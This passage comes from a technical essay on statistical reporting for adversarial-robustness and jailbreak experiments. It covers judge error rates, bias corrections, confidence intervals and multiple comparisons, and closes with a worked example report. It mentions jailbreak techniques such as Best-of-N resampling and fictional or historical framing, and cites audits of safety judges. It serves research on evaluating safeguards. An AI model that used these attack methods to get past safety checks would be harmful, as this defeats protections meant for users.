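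The criterion itself can be bad. Chouldechova and colleagues give the deliberately silly example of defining an unsafe response as one that contains the word "hibiscus". A simple program could apply this rule without error to any number of responses, and the resulting rate would be precise, but it wouldn't measure how often the model responds unsafely.

The list of requests can also be unrepresentative. Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench with 9,089 real user queries. On a common measure of text similarity, the benchmark prompts scored 0.18 with one another and 0.057 with the real queries. This comparison is weak evidence about attacks, because most of those users were not attempting any, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks. But finding no harm on one distribution of requests puts no upper limit on the harm rate under another unless something links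 the two.

### How a judge can create a difference

Let $\alpha$ be the true probability that an attack succeeds, according to the criterion. The judge's *true positive rate* (TPR) is the share of real successes that it marks as successes, and its *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of real failures that it marks as successes. With one response per request, the expected attack success rate over all requests is

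$$E(\text{ASR})=\text{TPR}\cdot\alpha+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this to show that the same judge can make two equally safe systems look different. The attack succeeds on each system half the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the responses from each. But the expected success rates under the judge's labels are 0.46 for system A and 0.60 for system B. These numbers imply the following error rates.

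| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Judge's TPR | 76% | 90% |
| Judge's FPR | 16% | 30% |
| Judge's accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

For system B, the calculation is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60. The judge is more lenient towards A's responses, missing more real successes and raising fewer false alarms. Overall accuracy does not show this because the two differences cancel.

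A larger experiment makes the mistake more likely. With 50 separate requests per system, an ordinary significance test with a nominal 5% false positive rate would wrongly show B to be less safe about 29% of the time. With 200 per system this rises to 81%, and with 1,000 the mistake is almost certain.

Judges can make different errors on different systems. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a 2024 attack paper by Andriushchenko and colleagues in which two judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made this mistake with other models. In the same paper, the attack success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a judge based on ChatGPT, which reversed the order.

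### An audit of judges on attacked models

The most direct evidence about judges comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026), which ran five attacks on four open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using 100 requests from HarmBench. An automatic judge, StrongREJECT, screened the responses, and people then rated 6,642 of those it had flagged as harmful. Ratings ran from 1 (explicit refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and 3 or more counted as harmful. The researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' ratings and agreed with 95% of them on whether the response was harmful.

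People rated 1,437 of the flagged responses harmful and 5,205 harmless, so StrongREJECT was right on only 22% of them. (The paper attaches the two percentages to the wrong counts, but it also reports that low ratings were the most common, which fits the counts given here.) The researchers then tested four other judges on 2,746 of the responses, chosen so that half were harmful for every combination of model and attack. Accuracy was often close to the 50% expected from guessing. For example, the HarmBench judge correctly classified 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's responses to unaltered requests and 58% of those from a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. On some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and wrong, so agreement between them did not guarantee accuracy.

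The near-chance result applies to a difficult set of responses. StrongREJECT had already flagged all of them as harmful, so the set leaves out the plain refusals that any judge gets right. Judges that make similar mistakes will also do badly on responses that one of them misclassified. The judges' accuracy on all responses to an attack is therefore probably much higher than 50%, but an attack's reported successes come entirely from flagged responses, where false alarms matter most.

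False alarms inflate measured success rates most for attacks that make many attempts. Best-of-N sends many randomly altered versions of a request, up to 10,000 in this study, and counts a success if the judge flags any of the responses. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, independently each time, it will almost certainly flag at least one of 10,000 refusals, and the attack will be counted as a success.

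To correct for this, the researchers multiplied each attack's success rate by the judge's *precision*, the share of flagged responses that people also considered harmful. In the case they highlight, this correction moved Best-of-N from the highest success rate to the lowest.

This correction can lower a rate but never raise one, because nobody rated the responses that StrongREJECT passed as safe. The harmful ones among them stay uncounted, and if StrongREJECT misses more successes for one attack than for another, the corrected ranking could also be wrong. The raters also judged compliance rather than usefulness, so malicious code that would not run could still count as harmful. A study of practical danger would need a different criterion and might find even fewer successes.

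### Correcting for the judge's errors

If the judge's error rates are known, an experimenter can solve the formula for the true rate:

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{\text{ASR}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This gives (0.60 − 0.30)/0.60 = 0.5 for system B and (0.46 − 0.16)/0.60 = 0.5 for system A, so the false difference disappears. This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) describes as a classical correction for measurement error.

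The correction removes bias but adds variance. Dividing by 0.60 makes the standard error two-thirds larger, even when the judge's error rates are known exactly. Usually the experimenter has to estimate those rates from human-labelled responses, which are expensive. If people label 100 of system B's responses and find 50 real successes, and the judge scores another 1,000, the corrected rate has a standard error of about 7.0 points. The 100 human labels alone would give a standard error of 5.0 points, so here the experimenter would do better to ignore the judge.

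Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, work out when a judge is worth using. They want to certify that a model's failure rate is below a limit $t$, which for a jailbreak test would be a limit on the attack success rate. Their procedure has three steps. People label a small set of responses, from which the experimenter estimates the TPR and FPR. The experimenter then converts the limit into the rate that the judge would report at that limit,

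$$t'=\text{FPR}+(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})\,t.$$

Finally, the model passes only if the judge's reported rate on a large set is far enough below $t'$. For a 5% risk of passing a model that is exactly at the limit, the cutoff is

$$t'-1.645\sqrt{\frac{t'(1-t')}{n_J}+t^2\,\frac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{n_1}+(1-t)^2\,\frac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{n_0}}.$$

Here $n_J$ is the number of responses that only the judge scored, and $n_1$ and $n_0$ are the numbers of real successes and real failures of the attack among the human-labelled responses. The last two terms under the root allow for uncertainty about the judge.

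Suppose the limit is 25%, the judge has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 10%, and the experimenter has 10,000 judged responses and 100 human-labelled ones, of which 25 are real successes. At a true rate of 25%, the judge would report 30%, so the converted limit is 30%. If the experimenter knew the judge's error rates exactly, the model would pass when the judge reported less than 29.2%, which corresponds to a true rate of about 24%. With estimated error rates, the cutoff falls to 25.0%, or a true rate of about 19%. Feng, Shen and colleagues call the resulting loss of power the "oracle gap". More judged responses would hardly reduce it, because nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the 100 human labels.

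For large samples, they prove that this test has more power than human labels alone only if

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})^2>\frac{t^2\,\dfrac{\text{TPR}(1-\text{TPR})}{\alpha}+(1-t)^2\,\dfrac{\text{FPR}(1-\text{FPR})}{1-\alpha}}{\alpha(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $t$ and $\alpha$ both near 50%, the left side is 0.36 and the right side is 0.60 for system B's judge, so the judge fails. A judge that errs equally often in both directions would need an accuracy of about 85% to pass.

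*Prediction-powered inference* is another family of methods that combines the human and judge labels, but without estimating the TPR and FPR. In its simplest form, it takes the judge's average on the large set and adds the average difference between human and judge labels on the small set. For system B, with the same 100 and 1,000 responses, its standard error is about 4.6 points. In experiments by Feng, Shen and colleagues on toxic comments, hate speech and chatbot responses, these methods often had more power than the researchers' own test, especially with poor judges. The researchers defend their test by arguing that explicit error rates help an experimenter choose a judge.

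None of this works well when successes are rare. If an attack succeeds 1% of the time, 100 human-labelled responses contain about one success, too few to estimate a TPR. Feng, Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their normal approximations may be poor for rare failures. The human labels can also be wrong. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that the estimated TPR and FPR then measure agreement with the labeller instead of with the truth, and the labeller's errors carry over into the corrected rate.

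### One failure against a clean run

Some people in security would say that an attack's success rate hardly matters. If a red team gets a model to give working instructions for a weapon and can do it again, the model has a weakness, whether the attack works once in ten attempts or once in 10,000. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this use of red teaming as an "existence proof" and instead criticize comparisons of rates.

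Kaur agrees that a reproduced failure answers a question that a clean run cannot. Suppose we want to know whether any attack can make a model produce some output, and the test would wrongly report a success 5% of the time if none could. A reproduced success then multiplies the odds that some attack can by 1/0.05, or 20. A clean run barely changes the odds, because a model with a rare weakness would probably pass too. The judge matters even here, since a high false positive rate makes any single success much less convincing.

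The answer changes if the question is how often the model fails. Kaur compares two hypotheses, a harm rate of $p$ and an acceptable rate of half that, $rp$ with $r=0.5$. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the observed result at the higher rate divided by its probability at the lower one. For no harmful responses in $n$ independent prompts, and for exactly one, it is

$$\Lambda_0=\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n}, \qquad \Lambda_1=\frac{1}{r}\left(\frac{1-p}{1-rp}\right)^{n-1}.$$

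A ratio below 1 favours the lower rate. For small $p$, the logarithm of $\Lambda_0$ is about $-np(1-r)$ and that of $\Lambda_1$ is about $\ln(1/r)-np(1-r)$. These are equally far from zero when

$$p=\frac{\ln(1/r)}{2n(1-r)}.$$

For 520 prompts, the size of AdvBench, this rate is 0.133%. A clean run is stronger evidence than a single harmful response when the rate is higher than that, and weaker when it is lower. The table shows how much each result changes the odds between the two hypotheses.

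| Higher rate $p$ | No harm in 520 | One harm in 520 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 times towards the lower rate | 6.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 times towards the lower rate | 1.8 times towards the lower rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 times towards the lower rate | 1.5 times towards the higher rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 times towards the lower rate | 1.95 times towards the higher rate |

At 1%, both results suggest that the true rate is lower. A model with a 1% rate would produce about five harmful responses in 520, and this one produced only one. The single response becomes evidence for the higher rate only when $p$ is below about 0.27%. Kaur is correct that a clean run can outweigh a failure, but the two are opposing evidence, with the clean run stronger, only when $p$ is between 0.13% and 0.27%.

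The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent and equally likely to cause harm. With ten prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, as before, the 520 prompts are equivalent to about 274 independent ones, and the crossing point rises to about 0.25%. Kaur treats this adjustment as a rough guide. An expert who tries 100 prompts, basing each on the response to the last, has run only one trial.

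That expert's single trial may be more informative than a large benchmark. Suppose a red-team campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and only 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails against a new model, the odds that the model is acceptable rise by a factor of nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a harmful response to raise the odds as much, if unsafe models respond harmfully to 0.1% of prompts and acceptable ones to 0.05%. A campaign that breaks 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones is much less informative, and five failures in a row would raise the odds by a factor of only 7.6. These percentages are invented, and real ones are hard to get because the experimenter has to try the campaign on models already known to be unsafe or acceptable. Still, the example is a good argument for improving attacks before collecting more prompts.

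### Sampling error in a valid measurement

Statisticians reply that bias and variance are separate faults, and that fixing one does not fix the other. Suppose the judge never errs and two attacks, each as strong as it can be, have true success rates of 50% and 60%. If each is tested on a separate set of 50 requests, the attack with the lower true rate will have the higher measured rate about 13% of the time. An observed rate of 25 out of 50 has a Wilson interval from 37% to 63%, and improving validity will not narrow it.

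Finding a bias in the judge also takes data. The false difference between systems A and B arose partly because the judge's false positive rate was 16% for one and 30% for the other. People would have to label about 138 harmless responses from each system to detect that gap with 80% power. An experimenter who checks 20 responses per system and sees no difference has learned very little about whether the judge is biased.

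Kaplan argues that some biases do not need correcting. When a judge scores the same model before and after a change, its errors cancel as long as they stay the same, unless the change falls entirely within its blind spots. By the judge formula, the expected difference is

$$(\text{TPR}-\text{FPR})(\alpha_1-\alpha_2),$$

so the cancellation is incomplete. With a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30%, a true change of 20 points appears as 12. The direction is right, but the experiment needs a larger sample to detect the change. Kaplan also found that most of the noise in his measurements came from the model's own variability and not from the judge, so more questions improved precision more than a better judge would have.

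The condition that the errors stay the same is reasonable for a small update to one model, but much less so for two models with different writing styles, or for two attacks when one of them produces garbled text. Weak attacks raise the same problem. A comparison of defences might still be valid if an attack were equally weak against all of them, but gradient masking weakens it against some defences and not others.

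Accepting a little bias is sometimes worthwhile because it can reduce variance. Shen and colleagues estimate the true rate and the judge's error rates together, but restrict the error rates to a range that is plausible given the human labels. This reduces variance but can introduce bias if the true error rates lie outside that range. In their tests, the mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with comparable methods. A version that estimates separate error rates for different levels of the judge's confidence reduced mean squared error by up to about 30%, with the largest gains when human labels were scarce.

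Sampling error matters even when researchers use a proof instead of an attack. For some image classifiers, they can prove that no perturbation within the budget changes the answer on a particular image, which removes doubt about attack strength. But as Carlini and colleagues point out, such proofs cover only the images tested. A claim about other images is still an estimate from a sample, so it needs an interval.

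Whether bias or sampling error is larger depends on the size of the experiment. For a rate $p$, a bias $b$ equals the standard error when the sample size is $n=p(1-p)/b^2$. With robust accuracy near 38%, a 12-point bias from a weak attack exceeds the standard error with more than about 16 images, so almost any published experiment would gain more from a better attack than from a larger sample. A 2-point bias does not exceed it until about 590 images. In a jailbreak test with 50 requests and a success rate near 50%, the standard error is 7 points, which is larger than the bias from a judge that overstates the rate by 5 points.

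## What published guidance asks for, and a complete worked report

Experimenters rarely know whether bias or sampling error is the larger problem, so a report should let readers judge both. Most published guidance covers only one.

### Checklists and official guidance

The 2019 checklist by Carlini and colleagues is mainly about making attacks strong enough. It treats a missing clean accuracy or an incomplete description of the attacks as a flaw that could invalidate a result. It also asks for success to be worked out example by example. If $f(a(x))$ is 1 when the classifier gets image $x$ right under attack $a$ and 0 otherwise, robust accuracy should be

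$$\operatorname*{mean}_{x}\,\min_{a} f(a(x)) \quad\text{rather than}\quad \min_{a}\,\operatorname*{mean}_{x} f(a(x)).$$

The first expression combines attacks image by image, as AutoAttack does, and the second gives the result of the best single attack. The checklist has no item on the number of inputs or on intervals. Its compilers warn against following it blindly and say that some of the strongest defences they knew of would fail some items.

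NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. One item asks whether the paper reports error bars, or similar information, for the experiments behind its main claims. Authors should say which source of variation the bars cover, how they calculated them, and whether they show a standard deviation or a standard error. The item also warns against symmetric bars that reach impossible values. For one success in 50, the normal interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.4% to 10.5%. The checklist doesn't mention statistical power or which inputs belong in the denominator.

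Authors may answer "no" if they give a good reason. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers of papers on evaluations and datasets that a "no" is typically not grounds for rejection. Zimmerli and colleagues answered "no" to the error-bar item for their study of 36 image models.

Some researchers think the item already goes too far. In *Standard error of what now*, Recht (2025) complains of "statistics creep" since 2021, when the checklist had a single line that gave variation across random seeds as its example. Recht finds the 2021 question reasonable because so much of machine learning relies on randomised algorithms. That question is too narrow for attack experiments. If the classifier and the attack are both deterministic, error bars across seeds have zero width, even though a different 1,000 images could easily move robust accuracy by three points.

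NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide to testing language models in January 2026, with sections on choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. NIST describes the practices as preliminary and voluntary. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) deals with uncertainty. It recommends stating the assumptions behind an interval and whether a score describes only the benchmark's own questions or all similar ones. NIST points out that two models can differ significantly on the benchmark's own questions but not on all similar ones. The paper proposes a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that gives each question its own difficulty. With data from 22 language models, this method produced narrower intervals for accuracy on all similar questions than a simple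 average did, but it requires more assumptions.

*Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on the NIST draft. It recommends using power analysis to choose the number of test items where possible, and reporting results with standard errors or intervals. It also recommends checking an automatic judge against human judgements on a representative sample. Red-team testing is outside its scope, but some of its advice applies there too, such as tuning settings on different items from those used for the final result. An experimenter who tries ten versions of an attack on the test images and reports the best will have chosen it partly by luck.

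The suggested split is 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for the final test. With 1,000 images, this might leave 250 for the final test, and the margin on a robust accuracy of 38% would grow from three percentage points to six. According to a footnote, the absolute number of items matters more than the percentages, so it is better to draw a few hundred extra images for tuning.

Kaur's template for red-team tests that find little or no harm is the most demanding of these lists. It includes the exact number of trials and harmful outcomes, what counts as one trial, the number of responses per prompt, how strongly those responses are correlated, an upper confidence bound, and a minimum detectable effect chosen in advance. It also includes how often the same procedure succeeds against a model known to be unsafe, because otherwise a clean result might only mean that the procedure never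 works.

| Guidance | Which inputs to count | How many to test | Intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini and colleagues | Report clean accuracy as well | No item | No item |
| NeurIPS | No item | No item | Error bars, with their source and method |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | State how repeated attempts combine into a score | Power analysis where possible | Standard errors or intervals |
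| Kaur | Exact counts, and what one trial is | Minimum detectable effect, chosen in advance | Exact bound, plus one adjusted for clustering |

No published survey appears to count how many robustness papers report intervals. The closest is Kaur's preliminary review of nine public disclosures about the safety of leading language models. Only one result in the nine documents included both an exact numerator and an exact denominator for a harm rate, and none included information about correlation between trials.

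The model card for Anthropic's Claude 2 reported harmful behaviour on 4 of 328 prompts, which gives an exact 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The developers sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in all, but did not say how many of those were harmful. So even with exact counts of prompts, readers can't calculate the harm rate for individual responses, which are what users receive.

### Many attacks on many models

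A paper that tests five attacks on six models can make ten pairwise comparisons per model, or 60 in all. If the attacks were all equally good, about three of the 60 would still be significant at the 5% level.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests. *Auto-ART* uses it for seven configurations and three metrics, which make 21 tests and a threshold of 0.05/21, or 0.0024. *Holm's method* is never stricter and gives the same protection. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and compares the $i$-th with

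$$\frac{0.05}{m-i+1},$$

stopping at the first one that exceeds its threshold. Either method keeps the chance of even one false positive at 5% or less. The *Benjamini–Hochberg method* is more lenient. It finds the largest $i$ for which the $i$-th p-value is at most $0.05\,i/m$, and accepts that result and all those with smaller p-values. It aims to keep the expected share of false positives among the significant results at 5%, which suits a broad search for promising attacks better than a claim that one particular attack is best.

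Several software packages can do these calculations. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a Python library for model tests. The library takes a table with one row per item and model, and returns Wilson or exact intervals, paired tests, clustered intervals, sample sizes and corrected comparisons. One of its paired tests randomly flips the sign of each item's difference and counts how often the average is at least as large as the observed one. When outcomes are either right or wrong, this is equivalent to McNemar's exact test, because items on which both models score the same don't affect the result.

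Chandrahas applied the library to the published MMLU scores of nine language models, which form 36 pairs. MMLU has 14,042 questions. After Holm's correction, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant, each with an adjusted p-value of 0.065.

This result is more fragile than it sounds. An ordinary test of two proportions on the published scores gives the following values.

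| Neighbours in the ranking | Gap | p-value before correction | Holm threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 points | 0.017 | 0.0167 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 points | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 points | 0.029 | 0.05 |

All three gaps would be significant without a correction. With Holm's method, the first p-value (0.0174) is just above its threshold (0.0167), and the method stops there. None of the three is therefore significant, even though the third p-value is below its own threshold. Under the Benjamini–Hochberg method, all 36 comparisons are significant.

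The scores for individual questions were not public, so Chandrahas had to treat the nine models as if each had answered a separate set of questions. He acknowledges that a paired test could only reduce the number of non-significant gaps. If two models' results on individual questions had a correlation of 0.5, all three gaps would be significant. The example demonstrates the correction well but is weak evidence that a third of the ranking is noise.

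Correcting for multiple comparisons requires more images. In the earlier example, two attacks have success rates of 50% and 55%, and exactly one of them succeeds on 15% of images. A single comparison needs about 470 images, and a Bonferroni correction for 60 comparisons raises that to about 1,050. An experimenter with one main question should therefore name that comparison in advance and test it without correction, then correct the rest or label them as exploratory.

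*ARMOR++* (2026), a paper on attacks against detectors of faked images, compares its attack with 12 others on one detector, using McNemar's exact test and Holm's correction. Where it lacks results for individual images, it doesn't claim to have tested the difference. It runs each attack with three random seeds and takes a majority vote for each image, so its Wilson intervals use 713 images rather than 2,139 runs. The image is the right unit of analysis, but the vote changes what the success rate means. If an attack had a 60% chance of success in each run on every image, it would count as successful on about 65% of images after the vote.

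### The running example as a full report

Suppose the experimenters ran two attacks on the 760 images that the classifier initially got right, and got the results used earlier to illustrate paired intervals. The attack details below are invented. A full report could read as follows.

> We drew 1,000 photographs at random from the 50,000 in the ImageNet validation set and excluded none. The classifier got 760 right before any attack, so its clean accuracy is 76.0% (95% Wilson interval 73.3% to 78.5%). We attacked only those 760, since the other 240 already count as failures. Both attacks are untargeted, have full knowledge of the classifier and may change each pixel by at most 4/255 of the brightness range. The old attack is projected gradient descent with 100 steps and one random start. The new attack uses a different loss function and 400 steps. We chose all settings on 300 other photographs,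 where doubling the number of steps did not raise either success rate. Before the test, we chose five percentage points as the smallest difference worth detecting, because the new attack takes four times as long and we would not adopt it for a smaller gain. The two attacks had different outcomes on about 15% of the tuning photographs the classifier got right. With 760 photographs and the same share, the power to detect a five-point difference is about 95%. We planned no other comparison. Each photograph is one trial, because we ran each attack once per photograph and the classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. The old attack succeeded on 380 of the 760 photographs, a conditional success rate of 50.0% (46.5% to 53.5%). Robust accuracy under this attack is 380 of 1,000, or 38.0% (35.0% to 41.0%). The new attack succeeded on 418, a conditional success rate of 55.0% (51.4%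 to 58.5%), which leaves a robust accuracy of 34.2% (31.3% to 37.2%). The new attack's conditional success rate is 5.0 points higher (2.3 to 7.7), with a p-value of 0.0005 by McNemar's exact test.

The paired outcomes belong in the report too.

| | New attack succeeds | New attack fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old attack succeeds | 342 | 38 | 380 |
| Old attack fails | 76 | 304 | 380 |
| Total | 418 | 342 | 760 |

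The totals don't show how much the two attacks' successes overlap. If the new attack succeeded on every image that the old one did plus another 38, the interval for the difference would be 3.5 to 6.5 points. The totals would be the same if the attacks had only 38 successes in common, but the interval would then be −1.9 to 11.9 points. Both attacks fail on only 304 images, so the example-by-example robust accuracy is 30.4% (27.6% to 33.3%), below the 34.2% for the better attack alone. From the totals, a reader could work out only that it lies between 0% and 34.2%.

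Readers also need to know the planned effect to interpret the result. The new attack is clearly better, but the experimenters wanted a gain of at least five points, and the interval includes gains as small as 2.3. Readers who saw only the p-value would not know that it is still unsettled whether to adopt the attack.

| Item | Who demands it | What a reader could not work out without it |
|---|---|---|
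| How the images were drawn, and any exclusions | Those who count every input, and anyone generalising to other images | Whether the test images were unusually easy or hard |
| The counts 1,000, 760 and 380 | Both sides of the dispute over denominators | How to convert one rate into the other, or check an interval |
| Conditional success rate | Those who attack only correctly classified inputs | How much damage the attack itself did |
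| Robust accuracy | Those who count every input | How often the classifier is right under attack |
| Planned effect and its reason | Those concerned with power | Whether the experimenters chose their target after seeing the result |
| Unit of analysis | Those concerned with intervals | Whether 760 outcomes are 760 independent trials |
| Paired outcomes | Those comparing attacks | The interval for the difference, and robust accuracy under both attacks |
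| Attack settings and the check on steps | Those who put validity first | Whether the classifier resisted the attack or the attack was weak |
| Number of comparisons | Those concerned with false positives | How many significant results to expect by chance |

Some of these items overlap, because both rates and their intervals follow from the three counts and the unit of analysis. The counts are essential even when the rates are printed for convenience, partly because they let readers catch mistakes. *Auto-ART* reports that its method detected 11 of 12 known cases of gradient masking, with an "exact binomial" interval of 64% to 100%. The exact interval for 11 of 12 is 62% to 99.8%, a small difference that readers could not have found from "92%" alone.

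### Extra items for a language model

A jailbreak report also needs the baseline success rate and the judge's error rates. In the earlier example, the model responded to each of 160 harmful requests once with the attack and once without it.

| | Success with the attack | Failure with the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without the attack | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Failure without the attack | 66 | 44 | 110 |
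| Total | 106 | 54 | 160 |

The 66% success rate under attack is 35 points above the baseline, with a paired interval of 26 to 44 points for the difference. Both those who would keep every request and those who want a control group demand the baseline, because the success rate under attack doesn't show by itself whether the attack helped.

Those who put validity first demand the judge's error rates, and *The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) shows how much can depend on them. The study combined 100 harmful requests with nine known kinds of attack, such as a fictional setting or a question about how people did something in the past. Two models each answered all 900 prompts. Eight judges, using the same instructions, then labelled every response as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. These are some of the results for one of the models, Qwen2.5-7B.

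| Judge | Labelled as compliance | Labelled as anything but a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0% | 38.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.9% | 52.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 22.0% | 58.7% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 24.8% | 61.2% |

The responses were identical, so the whole difference comes from the judges. The smallest judges mostly labelled harmful answers as evasions, probably because the instructions described evasion partly in terms of fiction and general overviews, which several of the attacks use to disguise a harmful answer. Gemini counted 26 fictional answers as compliance, and Llama counted none of them.

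Llama never used the compliance label on the second model's responses, yet it agreed with Gemini on 78.0% of them, so the overall agreement rate hid the problem. A judge that called everything a refusal would have agreed on 71.6%. Bin Safi therefore recommends publishing how often a judge used each label, which takes no extra effort and would have revealed the problem immediately. The eight recommended disclosures also include the judge's exact version and instructions, how often it contradicts itself, and the source of the requests, but not planned effects or confidence intervals.

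Gemini's labels are not ground truth either. People who labelled a sample of the Qwen responses found compliance in an estimated 27.1%, compared with 16.5% from Gemini's labels on the same items. The human sample is equivalent to only about 59 independent responses, so the estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. It suggests that the more lenient judges were closer to human opinion, but it is too imprecise to rank them.

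Readers can't tell what errors a judge makes from its name alone. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six scoring procedures, most of them built on the same language model, and finds that they differ substantially in how well they agree with people. It recommends reporting the kinds of errors a procedure makes and testing it on more than one set of attacks.

For the 160 requests, suppose people label randomly chosen responses until they have 50 real successes and 50 real failures. The judge marks 45 of the successes and 5 of the failures as successes, so its true positive rate is 90% and its false positive rate is 10%. If these rates hold both with and without the attack, the measured difference of 35 points corresponds to a true difference of about 44 points. But if the attack makes refusals look like answers and raises the false positive rate to 30% for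 attacked requests, the true difference is only about 34 points.

The report should therefore give both error rates separately for attacked and unaltered requests, with the number of human labels used to estimate each. Five false positives among 50 real failures is a rate of 10%, but the Wilson interval is 4% to 21%.
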